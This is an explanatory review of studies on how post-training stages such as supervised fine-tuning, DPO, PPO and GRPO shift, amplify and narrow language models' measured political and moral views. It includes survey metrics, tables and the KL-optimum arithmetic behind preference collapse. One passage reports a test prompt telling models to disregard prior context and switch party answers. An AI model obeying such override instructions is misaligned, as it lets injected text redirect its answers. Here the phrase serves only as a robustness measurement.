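1. **Use the same prompt for both versions.** Give both models identical plain text, then test the assistant again in its normal chat format. If the assistant's score changes between the two, the difference is an effect of format and does not count as part of the shift.
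2. **Report what the score leaves out.** Publish the share of probability that falls on the listed options, and count refusals, hedges and unusable answers separately. Do this for each language, because the losses can be very uneven. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), at most 1.8% of answers in English were unusable, while every model had high rates in Persian.
3. **Vary the order and publish each result.** Use every order for short scales and a balanced sample for longer ones. When working with probabilities, average the log-odds instead of the percentages.
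4. **Pair every statement with its opposite.** Report how often the model agrees with both, and treat an answer as a position only if the two responses fit together.
5. **Vary the wording and sample enough.** Use several paraphrases and lead-ins. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, recommends dozens of samples and more than one metric. He also recommends having the model reason before it answers, but post-training teaches that skill, so it belongs in a separate test.
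6. **Check that the model can use the format.** Mix in easy factual questions with the same layout, and set a pass mark before looking at the political scores. If a base model can't reliably pick the right answer to those, record its political position as unmeasured and not as centrist.
7. **Repeat the comparison with a different method.** Questionnaire Modeling and written answers have different weaknesses from direct multiple choice, so a shift that appears in all three is unlikely to come from any one of them.
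8. **Recalculate the shift on stable items.** Choose the questions that both versions answer consistently across orders and paraphrases, and report the shift on those next to the overall figure. If the two figures are close, noise in the base model is probably not the cause. If the shift mostly disappears, the original result was largely a measure of how much better the assistant had become at answering surveys.

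## Which training stage moves the views, and by how much

A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of all the post-training stages. To separate their effects, researchers can save copies of a model during training and question each copy, or write training data whose political content they control. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did both in *Value Drifts*, where they post-trained four base models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion.

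Their test has 550 questions, 50 on each of eleven topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. The questions come from prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for an earlier dataset. The model writes five free-text answers to each question, and GPT-4o estimates the probability that each answer supports the topic, is neutral or opposes it. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. Averaging these probabilities over a topic's questions gives, for example, 0.30 for support, 0.60 for neutral and 0.10 for opposition.

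The study describes changes in these numbers with two measures. Drift magnitude is the change in one of them between the start and the end of a training stage:

$$M_s = v_{\text{end}}(s) - v_{\text{start}}(s)$$

where $s$ is support, neutral or oppose. Drift time is the share of the stage's training steps that pass before the number comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. If neutral answers rise from 30% to 60% in a stage of 1,000 steps and come that close to their peak after 200, the drift magnitude is 0.30 and the drift time is 0.20.

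### Two fine-tuning datasets, two sets of views

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on one of two public datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and the English part they used has about 256,000 training examples. Alpaca consists of about 47,000 instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples. Both datasets are mainly meant to teach a model to follow instructions, and neither is meant to teach it political views.

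Fine-tuning moved the models' views toward the stance of the training data. On immigration, fine-tuning the 3B Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with most of the change in the first 9% of training steps. Fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72% in WildChat were neutral, while 67% in Alpaca were supportive. In a closer check of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. Much of the neutrality therefore came from copying GPT-3.5's refusals.

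This partly answers Rozado's objection that fine-tuning may only reveal a lean from pretraining. Both copies of the Llama model started from the same base and learned to follow instructions, so if fine-tuning only revealed hidden views, the two copies should have shown the same ones. The speed of the change is harder to interpret because the base model received only the question and the word "Response:", so some of the early movement may come from learning to answer at all.

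The rise in support after training on Alpaca may not be political either. On seven of the eleven topics, including abortion, climate action and LGBTQ+ rights, support is the left-wing position, so training a model to speak well of whatever it is asked about would move it to the left on all seven. Bhatia and colleagues connect the result to earlier findings that synthetic instruction data tend to be overly agreeable. The death penalty can be used to check this explanation, because a model that had only become more agreeable should support that more often too.

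### What ordinary preference data change

The researchers then continued training with two popular preference datasets, each cut to about 61,000 pairs. In UltraFeedback, a language model scored the responses, while HH-RLHF contains comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the frozen reference model and instead trains until the preferred response is more likely than the rejected one by a fixed margin. They conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no value drift". The published changes for UltraFeedback are larger than that phrase suggests:

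| Topic | Support, PPO | Neutral, PPO | Support, DPO | Neutral, DPO | Support, SimPO | Neutral, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.18 | −0.17 |
| Climate action | +0.20 | −0.18 | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.27 | −0.24 |

Neutral answers became less common in all nine cases. With PPO and SimPO, nearly all of the lost neutral answers became supportive, which on these topics means a move to the left. SimPO's change of 0.18 on immigration is larger than the 0.15 that fine-tuning on Alpaca produced in the 3B Llama model. Preference optimization did change the answers, though much less than fine-tuning on WildChat did.

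Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to the preference data. They estimated the stance of the preferred and the rejected response in each pair and found that in most pairs the stances were nearly the same. The responses usually differed in length, tone or style instead. If both responses to a question about immigration are balanced, training the model to prefer the better-written one should do little to change its position.

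The training settings may matter too. The learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, was 40 times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for PPO and SimPO. These settings are normal, so the result probably reflects ordinary practice well, but it is weaker evidence of how far preference optimization can shift a model's views.

### Preference pairs that disagree

To test the explanation, the researchers built preference data in which the responses clearly disagree. For each of 9,453 prompts on the eleven topics from the two datasets, a large Qwen model wrote one response in favor of a position and one against it. One version of the data always marks the supportive response as preferred, and the other always marks the opposing response. The table gives the results for the 3B Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat, averaged here over the eleven topics.

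| Algorithm | Change in support when support is preferred | Change in opposition when opposition is preferred |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| SimPO | +0.17 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.42 | +0.49 |

DPO could move the model a long way in either direction. On abortion, support rose by 0.84 with one version of the data and opposition rose by 0.90 with the other. Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO strengthens a model's existing stance and shifts it only partway towards the opposite one. Their example is immigration, where support rose by 0.53 and opposition by 0.46. The averages do not show this pattern, though support may have started higher on some topics and so had less room to rise.

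The differences between the algorithms are also less secure than they look, because DPO ran with a learning rate 20 times that of the other two. The researchers attribute PPO's lack of effect to its KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts. But PPO had a strong effect on a model fine-tuned on Alpaca. When opposition was preferred, it rose by an average of 0.36, compared with 0.27 for DPO. One possible reason is that PPO learns only from answers the model itself produces. A model that usually refuses will seldom produce an opposing answer for the reward model to score highly. (The published magnitudes for the Alpaca-trained Llama and Qwen models are identical in every cell, which looks like a copying error, so this result may hold for only one of them.)

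### How an imbalance in the data grows

Real training data seldom take one side every time. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of mixing two sides in known proportions. They used the Pew questions in OpinionQA and compared two groups of Americans at a time: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with no more than a high school education, or evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They represented each group by its most common answer and kept only questions on which the two groups' answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. This makes the groups look further apart than they are. On many of the party questions, Democrats and Republicans had similar distributions of answers and differed only in which answer was most common.

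For each pair of groups, the researchers set aside half of the questions for testing and reworded each of the others 25 times. For the parties, this produced 2,500 training examples. They varied the share of examples with the first group's answer from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. SFT trains the model to imitate the answer in each example, and DPO uses it as the preferred answer. GRPO

 draws the target answer at random in the chosen proportion each time a prompt comes up and rewards only responses that match it.

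Researchers trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B along five paths. All five began with SFT, and four continued with DPO, GRPO or both in either order. Only the last stage of each path used the lopsided mixture, and any earlier stages used balanced data.

The agreement score compares how often the trained model gives each group's answer:

$$\mathrm{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

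Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the model's answer matches the first and the second group. If a model matches one group 150 times and the other 30 times, its agreement with the first group is 150/180, or 0.83. Answers that match neither group do not count. The amplification score compares agreement with $p$, the first group's share of the training data:

$$\mathrm{Amp} = \begin{cases}\mathrm{Agr}-p & \text{if } p>0.5\\ p-\mathrm{Agr} & \text{if } p<0.5\end{cases}$$

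If 70% of the training examples had the first group's answer, amplification in this example is 0.83 − 0.70 = 0.13, so the model is more skewed toward that group than its training data was.

The next table averages the published scores over the three models and three pairs of groups, for mixtures from 10 to 90%, excluding the balanced one. The highest possible average is 25 points. A model that stayed evenly split for every mixture would score −25.

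| Training path | Amplification, questions in training | Amplification, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

SFT followed by DPO amplified the imbalance most, reaching about two thirds of the maximum, and SFT alone came close. The training sequences that ended in GRPO amplified it least. DPO followed by GRPO amplified it about a third as much as the reverse order. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its sampled answers are nearly all the same, which leaves GRPO little to learn from.

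Some of this amplification comes from the scoring, which counts only the model's most probable answer. If 70% of the examples for every question give the Democratic answer and the model learns that proportion exactly, its most probable answer is always the Democratic one and its agreement score is 1. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the full probabilities. Amplification remained but was smaller on every path, and it fell most for SFT alone. The ranking of the paths depends partly on the scoring method, although preference optimization also has a mathematical tendency to favor majorities.

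The models learned a good deal about the new questions, even though their scores on them were negative. Average amplification was about −3 on the party questions and −5 on the religion questions, compared with −25 for a model that had learned nothing. After training on some of a party's opinions, the models adopted many of its others. The average for education was about −15, plausibly because a party's positions appear together in pretraining text, while the opinions of college graduates are less closely linked. Such links could also allow a small number of political examples in a fine-tuning dataset to affect answers on issues that the dataset never mentions.

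Reasoning before answering reduced amplification. In this version of the experiment, the SFT and DPO training examples included 60 to 120 words of reasoning that GPT-5.4 had written to support the assigned answer, and the trained model wrote its own reasoning before choosing. The models still learned to favor whichever group supplied more of the data, but agreement stayed close to that group's share, so a 70% mixture produced agreement of roughly 0.7. On the two paths that ended in DPO, amplification was negative. Perhaps reasoning leads the model to different sides on different questions, whereas when answering directly it would choose the majority's side each time.

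### Undoing a learned preference

Liu and colleagues tested whether more training on balanced data corrects a model's political lean. They first fine-tuned models on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers. The eleven Llama versions ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 in their agreement with Democrats.

A second round of SFT returned agreement to 0.5 for all three model families and all eleven starting points when the new data were between 40 and 60% Democratic. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started. DPO brought a strongly partisan model back to the middle only when a clear majority of the answers in its data came from the other party.

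The DPO objective predicts this. If each of two answers is preferred half the time, their rewards should be equal. Because DPO measures reward relative to the model's starting probabilities, the best solution for balanced data is the one in which

$$\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

A model that starts with nine-to-one odds for the Democratic answer should keep those odds. The loss on balanced SFT data is lowest when the model gives even odds, whatever odds it started with.

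GRPO has a different weakness. If a model gives the Republican answer in all eight attempts, there is no Democratic answer to reward. Paths with both DPO and GRPO were the hardest to reverse. When GRPO came last, no mixture restored equal agreement for four of the eleven Llama models, five of the Qwen models and eight of the OLMo models. When DPO came last, the numbers were three, seven and zero. These models had gone through the skewed mixture twice before the final stage, which must have made reversal harder. The learning rate for SFT was 40 times that for DPO and GRPO, so some of SFT's ability to reverse a preference may come from its larger updates.

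A model trained toward one party and later moved back to the center can still behave differently from one that stayed there. When the prompt included an instruction to disregard everything before it and give the other party's answer, Llama models whose first round of training was balanced switched sides on 33% of the relevant questions. Those whose first round favored one party switched on 5 to 7%, even when later training had changed their preference.

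Reversals were also easy to undo. Some Llama models first learned Republican answers, then Democratic ones in a second stage. When the researchers removed half of the change made by the second stage, 59% of these models' Democratic answers turned Republican, compared with 1% or less in models trained towards the same party twice. This is partly expected because the procedure weakens the second stage and leaves the first at full strength. But it means that two models with the same score on a political questionnaire may respond very differently to further training.

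### Why the two studies agree about DPO

DPO hardly changed the models' views when Bhatia and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, but it amplified the imbalance most in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The data account for most of the difference. The two responses in an UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF pair seldom differ in stance, while every pair in Liu and colleagues' experiment sets one group's answer against the other's. When Bhatia and colleagues used pairs that did differ in stance, DPO changed their models' views a lot too.

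In a pipeline with ordinary preference data, supervised fine-tuning probably causes most of the shift in measured views, but preference optimization can shift them as much when its pairs contain a political contrast. To predict the effect of a preference dataset, researchers need to know how often the preferred and rejected responses take different sides, and which side the preferred response usually takes, in addition to the counts of left-leaning and right-leaning documents that Ceron and colleagues made for Olmo 3.

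It is less certain that the finding carries over to the largest assistants. No model in either study had more than 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues mostly trained theirs only on survey answers and had them reply with an option number. Amplification persisted, though, when they mixed in general tasks or started from already post-trained models. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues that attributes the safety behavior of Google's Gemini mainly to supervised fine-tuning. This is some evidence from a much larger system, but it concerns safety rather than politics.

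### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

A model trained on another model's answers can acquire that model's preferences, even if the answers have nothing to do with politics. Liu and colleagues chose pairs of Llama 3.1 8B models with opposite preferences to act as teachers. In the party experiment, one teacher in each pair agreed with Democrats about three quarters of the time and the other about one quarter. Each answered 5,000 questions from one of three standard tests, which cover pronoun reference, general knowledge and school mathematics. The researchers then trained smaller base models, the students, to reproduce those answers, and measured the difference between the two students:

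$$\Delta = \mathrm{Agr}(\text{student of teacher 1}) - \mathrm{Agr}(\text{student of teacher 2})$$

If the students learned only the task, this difference should be about zero. It was positive on average for each of the three tests, three student models, pairs of groups and teacher training paths. Teachers trained with SFT and then GRPO passed on their preferences most strongly, and those trained with SFT and then DPO least strongly.

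One weakness is that the students were base models, and the ones the researchers checked before training chose the first option on at least 95% of the survey questions. If a student picked up its teacher's habit of choosing the option in a certain position, its agreement score could change even if it responded to the content as before. This is less likely for the mathematics problems, which the teachers answered in free text, but repeating the survey with the options in another order would be a better test.

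Rozado suggests that assistants from different companies lean the same way because they learned from ChatGPT's text. This result, if it holds up, makes that explanation more plausible. It would also make it harder to interpret an experiment that retrained Olmo 3 without the political documents in its post-training data. If the model still moved left, it could have picked up the preference from other language models' answers about mathematics or code.

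## Whether post-training narrows the range of views

The amplification that Liu and colleagues measured can make a model's answers more uniform whichever group it favors, so the spread of answers has to be tested separately. The falling variance in Aldahoul and colleagues' paired political tests isn't a suitable measure, because it depends only on the share of conservative answers. A proper test compares a model's whole distribution of answers to a question with the range of answers people give.

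### OpinionQA and the American public

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA to make this comparison. They gave its 1,498 questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, and rescaled the probabilities of the listed options. They then compared each model's distribution with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it, using the Wasserstein distance $W$. This distance counts how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and how many steps along the answer scale it has to go. With $N$ options, the similarity on one question is

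$$1-\frac{W}{N-1}$$

Suppose people split evenly between the first two of four options. If a model puts all its probability on the first option, half of that probability would have to move one option over to match people's answers, so $W$ is 0.5 and the similarity is 0.83. If the model puts all its probability on the last option, $W$ is 2.5 and the similarity is 0.17.

The base models' views were closest to those of moderates, people with lower incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. The views of OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closest to those of liberals and people with high incomes and more education. Feedback training does not always have this effect, since AI21's feedback-trained model still resembled the base models. The table compares an OpenAI base model, davinci, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning.

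| Group | Similarity to davinci | Similarity to text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The post-trained model was closer to liberals than to conservatives, but it was further from liberals than the base model was. The reason is its lack of spread. It typically gave more than 99% probability to a single option, while liberals disagree with one another on many of these questions. When Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's answers towards its most common one, text-davinci-003 matched liberals and moderates well. It had the majority position of these groups without their internal disagreement. (The two models may differ in more than post-training, since OpenAI published little about either.)

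Noise may explain part of the base models' advantage, because near-even answers look fairly similar to those of any divided public. The base model ada, OpenAI's smallest, was more similar to each of the five ideological groups than any of the other eight models was. When the researchers told models to answer as a member of a particular group, ada was the only one whose similarity to that group did not improve.

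### Comparisons between countries

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, applied the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested an Anthropic model trained with RLHF and constitutional AI, and its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions it was far more certain than the public in any of these countries. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

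The study did not include a base model, but the researchers varied the amount of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched.

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families at different stages of training. It used 245 of the same questions, which people in seven countries had answered, and measured how much more each model agreed with Americans than with people in the other countries. For Llama 2, post-training widened this gap from 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points for Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 for China. The base model agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans by 2.5 points, while the chat version agreed more with Americans by 3.5. Agreement with Germans and Australians did not change significantly relative to agreement with Americans. The other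 families of assistants showed similar trends.

These changes are small, and American raters cannot have directly caused all of them, because GPT-4 supplied the preference judgments for three of the four finished assistants. Training also does not necessarily pass a reward model's preferences on to the assistant. The reward model for Starling, one of the four assistants, ranked countries much as Americans do in Gallup polls, with a rank correlation of 0.85 for the 2023 poll. But Starling itself kept roughly the ranking of its base model, probably because such questions were rare in training.

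*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) shows more clearly how much spread is lost. It measures the Jensen–Shannon distance between models' and people's answers, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For Gemma 7B, post-training raised the distance from Americans from 0.36 to 0.52, from Japanese people from 0.33 to 0.51, and from Germans from 0.35 to 0.51. The Llama models changed in the same way. For GPT-3, the distance from Americans rose only from 0.40 to 0.42, and the distance from people on a personality questionnaire fell. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about the GPT-3 results because they could not confirm that the two versions were a matching pair from before and after post-training.

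After post-training, Gemma's answers were further from those of three quite different publics, by almost the same amount in each case. A general loss of spread would produce this pattern, while a shift towards one country's opinions would not, and the entropy of the answers did fall. The base models did not closely match any of the publics either. The American and Japanese publics are only 0.26 apart, which is less than the distance from any of the base models to either of them.

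### Newer models

The narrowing persists in models from 2025 and 2026. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) had models play respondents to the World Values Survey from twelve countries. Each prompt described a real respondent in about 60 words, including age, religion and general outlook, and the model predicted that person's answer to one of six questions. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the predictions varied as much as the real answers.

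| Model | Spread relative to people |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 1.22 |
| Tulu 3 70B, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.59 |
| Tulu 3 70B, after DPO | 0.64 |
| Tulu 3 70B, after reinforcement learning | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.65 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.87 |

Tulu 3 is the Allen Institute's post-trained version of the Llama base model in the first row, so the first four rows show the same model at successive stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning removed about half the spread, and the later stages restored almost none of it.

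A model can have a ratio below 1 and still predict as well as its information allows. If a description accounts for a quarter of the variance in people's answers, a model that always makes the best guess for each description has a ratio of 0.5, the square root of a quarter. But better guessing explains only part of the drop in Llama's ratio. Fine-tuning reduced the average error from 1.12 to 0.93 steps on the scale but raised the share of exactly correct answers by only 0.9 percentage points. Ziaei fine-tuned the DPO version of Tulu further on survey answers, which lowered its ratio to 0.50. Sampling at a temperature of 1 instead of 0 added randomness but raised the ratio only to 0.51. The further fine-tuned model kept between 70% and 87% of the human spread for Western countries but 11% for Nigeria.

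In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues interviewed the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 14B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B on 59 economic questions from Pew, without giving answer options. Another model sorted the free-text replies into Pew's answer categories. The researchers sampled the post-trained models at a raised temperature to encourage variety. Even so, the share of answers that would have to change to match the public's was higher after post-training in all three pairs. It rose from 26% to 46% for Qwen and from 27% to 43% for the larger Olmo.

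An even split over the four options would also have scored 27%, so on this measure the base models were hardly better than chance. But when the measure took the order of the options into account, they beat the even split in 20 of 21 comparisons. They also reproduced which groups of Americans disagree most with each other, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75. These results are the best evidence that base models contain a real range of opinion, which post-training then reduces. They come from small and medium models, though, because developers do not release the base versions of their largest ones.

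Studies of the overall variety in models' answers find larger losses but are weaker evidence about views. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) collected ten answers to each question and grouped them by shared word pairs. The answers fell into 9.3 clusters on average for the Qwen3 14B base model and 3.6 for the post-trained version. The questions come from TruthfulQA and concern facts, not views.

The stage at which variety disappears also differs between models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) finds that a reasoning model lost it during supervised fine-tuning, while an ordinary assistant kept some until DPO removed much of what remained. The study connects the timing to the training data and recommends against training on answers from only one or two teacher models. But more varied data may not be enough. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), a study of the metaphors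 that models choose, finds that fine-tuning strongly amplified the base model's existing favorites but did not create new ones.

### How a small majority becomes near-unanimity

Preference optimization can narrow a model's answers even if the raters represent the public perfectly and the reward model makes no errors. RLHF and DPO both maximize the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the solution:

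$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective equals $-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the best the model can do. For two answers, A and B, the solution becomes

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\;e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

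Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in reward is $\ln(0.6/0.4)=\ln 1.5=0.405$. If the model starts with equal probabilities for A and B, its odds of choosing A after training are $1.5^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the model chooses A 60% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, they are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so it chooses A 98% of the time.

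| Raters who prefer A | A's share, β = 1 | A's share, β = 0.5 | A's share, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |

With no penalty, as in the last stage of Olmo 3, the optimum gives A 100% however small its majority. The starting odds matter too. If the model gives A 80% before training, A ends up with 86% at $\beta=1$, although only 60% of raters prefer it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that the result matches the raters' split in general only when $\beta$ is 1 and the model starts out even. They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the minority's answer practically disappears. *The One-Word Census* (2026), a study of how often 105 models choose the same answer, cites related work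 showing that under common settings of this objective, the optimal distribution has a single peak.

The calculation treats disagreement between raters as noise around one shared reward, and it needs comparisons in which the two answers take different sides. Bhatia and colleagues found few of those in two popular datasets. The calculation also assumes that training reaches the optimum and that rewards keep their original scale, which matters because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The 98% therefore describes the objective's optimum, and a real model may fall well short of it.

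This mechanism also cannot explain the biggest loss Ziaei measured, because that came from supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward. If the answers in nearly all the examples are alike, perhaps because one teacher model wrote them, imitating them is enough to narrow the model's range of answers.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$. The optimum is then proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, and A gets 60% whatever the starting odds. On its own, this bonus also encouraged meaningless text, and a small model's perplexity rose from about 7 to over 2,300. They therefore apply it only to responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model. This version reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama 2 7B and by 41% for the smaller model.

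*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) drops the reward and looks for a model whose answers people prefer to those of any other model, again with a KL penalty. In the example above, a penalty weight of 0.1 would give A a 73% share. This method reduces the narrowing but does not remove it, because A's share still approaches 100% as the weight approaches zero.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Whether narrowing does harm depends on what people use the model for. Sorensen and colleagues define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

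- Overton pluralism means that a response covers all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time.
- Steerable pluralism means that the model faithfully takes on a perspective when someone asks for it, such as that of a religion or a school of philosophy.
- Distributional pluralism means that the model gives each answer as often as a particular population does.

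The survey comparisons above mostly test distributional pluralism. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that each of the three kinds of pluralism needs its own evidence, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Suppose a hundred people ask a model for advice on whether their country should legalize euthanasia, and the public is split 60 to 40 in favor. A distributionally pluralistic model would argue for legalization in about 60 conversations and against it in about 40, so each person would hear only one side, chosen by chance. An Overton pluralistic model would give everyone the same overview of the arguments. By any measure of spread across answers, the second model has collapsed, but it is clearly the better adviser. Collapse is harmful when the model argues the same side to everyone.

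Ordinary post-training may produce some Overton pluralism by itself. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that this pluralism is compatible with current methods, since longer replies usually mention several perspectives. Sorensen and colleagues are less confident, because people tend to prefer assertive answers and may reward a model for choosing a side. Most of the neutral answers that Bhatia and colleagues checked in WildChat were refusals, which give the user no perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single model to cover several views directly. Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable, and including too many creates a false balance between good and bad evidence.

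A survey simulation has to reproduce the distribution of people's answers, so narrowing makes it less accurate. A researcher who relied on Ziaei's fine-tuned model would conclude that Nigerians nearly all agree with one another. Researchers can often avoid this problem by using a base model, as Grief-Albert and colleagues recommend for generating text.

Safety refusals should have almost no spread. If 90% of raters want a model to refuse to help with a poisoning, a model that matched the raters would help one time in ten, so a poisoner could get help by asking repeatedly. With $\beta=0.1$ and equal starting odds, the optimum favors refusal by $9^{10}$ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. Developers want this effect for refusals, but the same arithmetic nearly eliminates a 40% minority view on euthanasia. Standard training uses the same $\beta$ for every prompt, so a developer cannot set the spread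 separately for poisons and euthanasia.

### Many views on request

A defender of current assistants can reply that a model's default answer matters less than the range of views it can produce when asked. There is good evidence that post-trained models can still describe the range of public opinion. Grief-Albert and colleagues also asked each model to state what percentage of Americans would choose each option. The post-trained version was more accurate in two of the three pairs and about equally accurate in the other. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, misplacing 14% of the public, whereas an even split across the options would misplace 27%.

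Current models can also vary their output on request. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), asking for diversity made teaching materials by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 28% less similar to each other in meaning. For the smaller open models, the reduction was only 12%.

Models are less reliable when they have to adopt a view. When Durmus and colleagues asked the Anthropic model how someone from Russia would answer a question about sex between unmarried adults, the model changed its answer but still concentrated its probability on one option. The probability of "morally unacceptable" rose from 0.8% to 73.9%, though only about 31% of Russians gave that answer. The model gave "morally acceptable", which 42% of Russians chose, a probability of 0.5%.

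When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked post-trained models to speak as Democrats, Protestants and members of other groups, the models exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size. Base models understated them by about 30%. In earlier tests by Santurkar and colleagues, naming a group in the prompt usually brought a model somewhat closer to that group's views, but models still represented some groups better than others.

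*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) most directly challenges the reply that users can still ask a model for other views. It finds that post-training weakens a model's ability to take on a perspective given in the prompt, and that the loss grows with training pressure. If so, a developer who trains harder for a consistent default also makes the model less able to express other views when users ask for them.

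## Moral foundations and moral dilemmas before and after post-training

Researchers have also measured how models rank moral values and what they would do in a dilemma. Many of these questions have no obvious left-wing or right-wing answer, so they can show whether post-training changes more than a model's politics. Researchers have found little evidence so far that post-training changes which values a model ranks highest. But models trained on human preferences often answer hard cases firmly, and in one direct comparison, researchers traced a preference for inaction to post-training.

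### Early scores on the moral foundations

In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to four versions of GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM. They asked each of the 30 questions 50 times and kept the most common rating. To compare a model with a group of people, they added up the differences between the model's and the group's scores on the five foundations. The human scores came from earlier surveys of anonymous internet users, American students and Korean students, with separate averages for liberals, moderates and conservatives.

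When the prompt did not mention politics, four of the five models were closest to a conservative group. The exception, DaVinci3, was closest to Korean moderates. Abdulhai and colleagues believe OpenAI trained this version of GPT-3 with RLHF. They suggest that the training data may have had a slight conservative bias, which reinforcement learning then corrected.

This seems to conflict with the evidence that pretraining text leans left, but the questionnaire may explain the discrepancy. Conservatives rate the five foundations more evenly than liberals do. If liberals rate them 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1, and conservatives rate each of them 3, then a model that gives every item a 3 regardless of content is at a distance of 0 from the conservatives and 6 from the liberals. Indifferent answers therefore look conservative on this questionnaire, even though random answers look centrist on a political test.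 DaVinci2, the version before DaVinci3, did rate the foundations fairly evenly, though it rated fairness and care highest.

DaVinci3 was also closer to American conservatives (a distance of 2.90) than to American liberals (3.87). For DaVinci2, the distances were 2.57 and 4.83, so the newer version was closer to liberals and farther from conservatives. However, this probably compares two post-trained models, since a later study lists OpenAI's text-davinci-002, apparently the same model as DaVinci2, as already fine-tuned.

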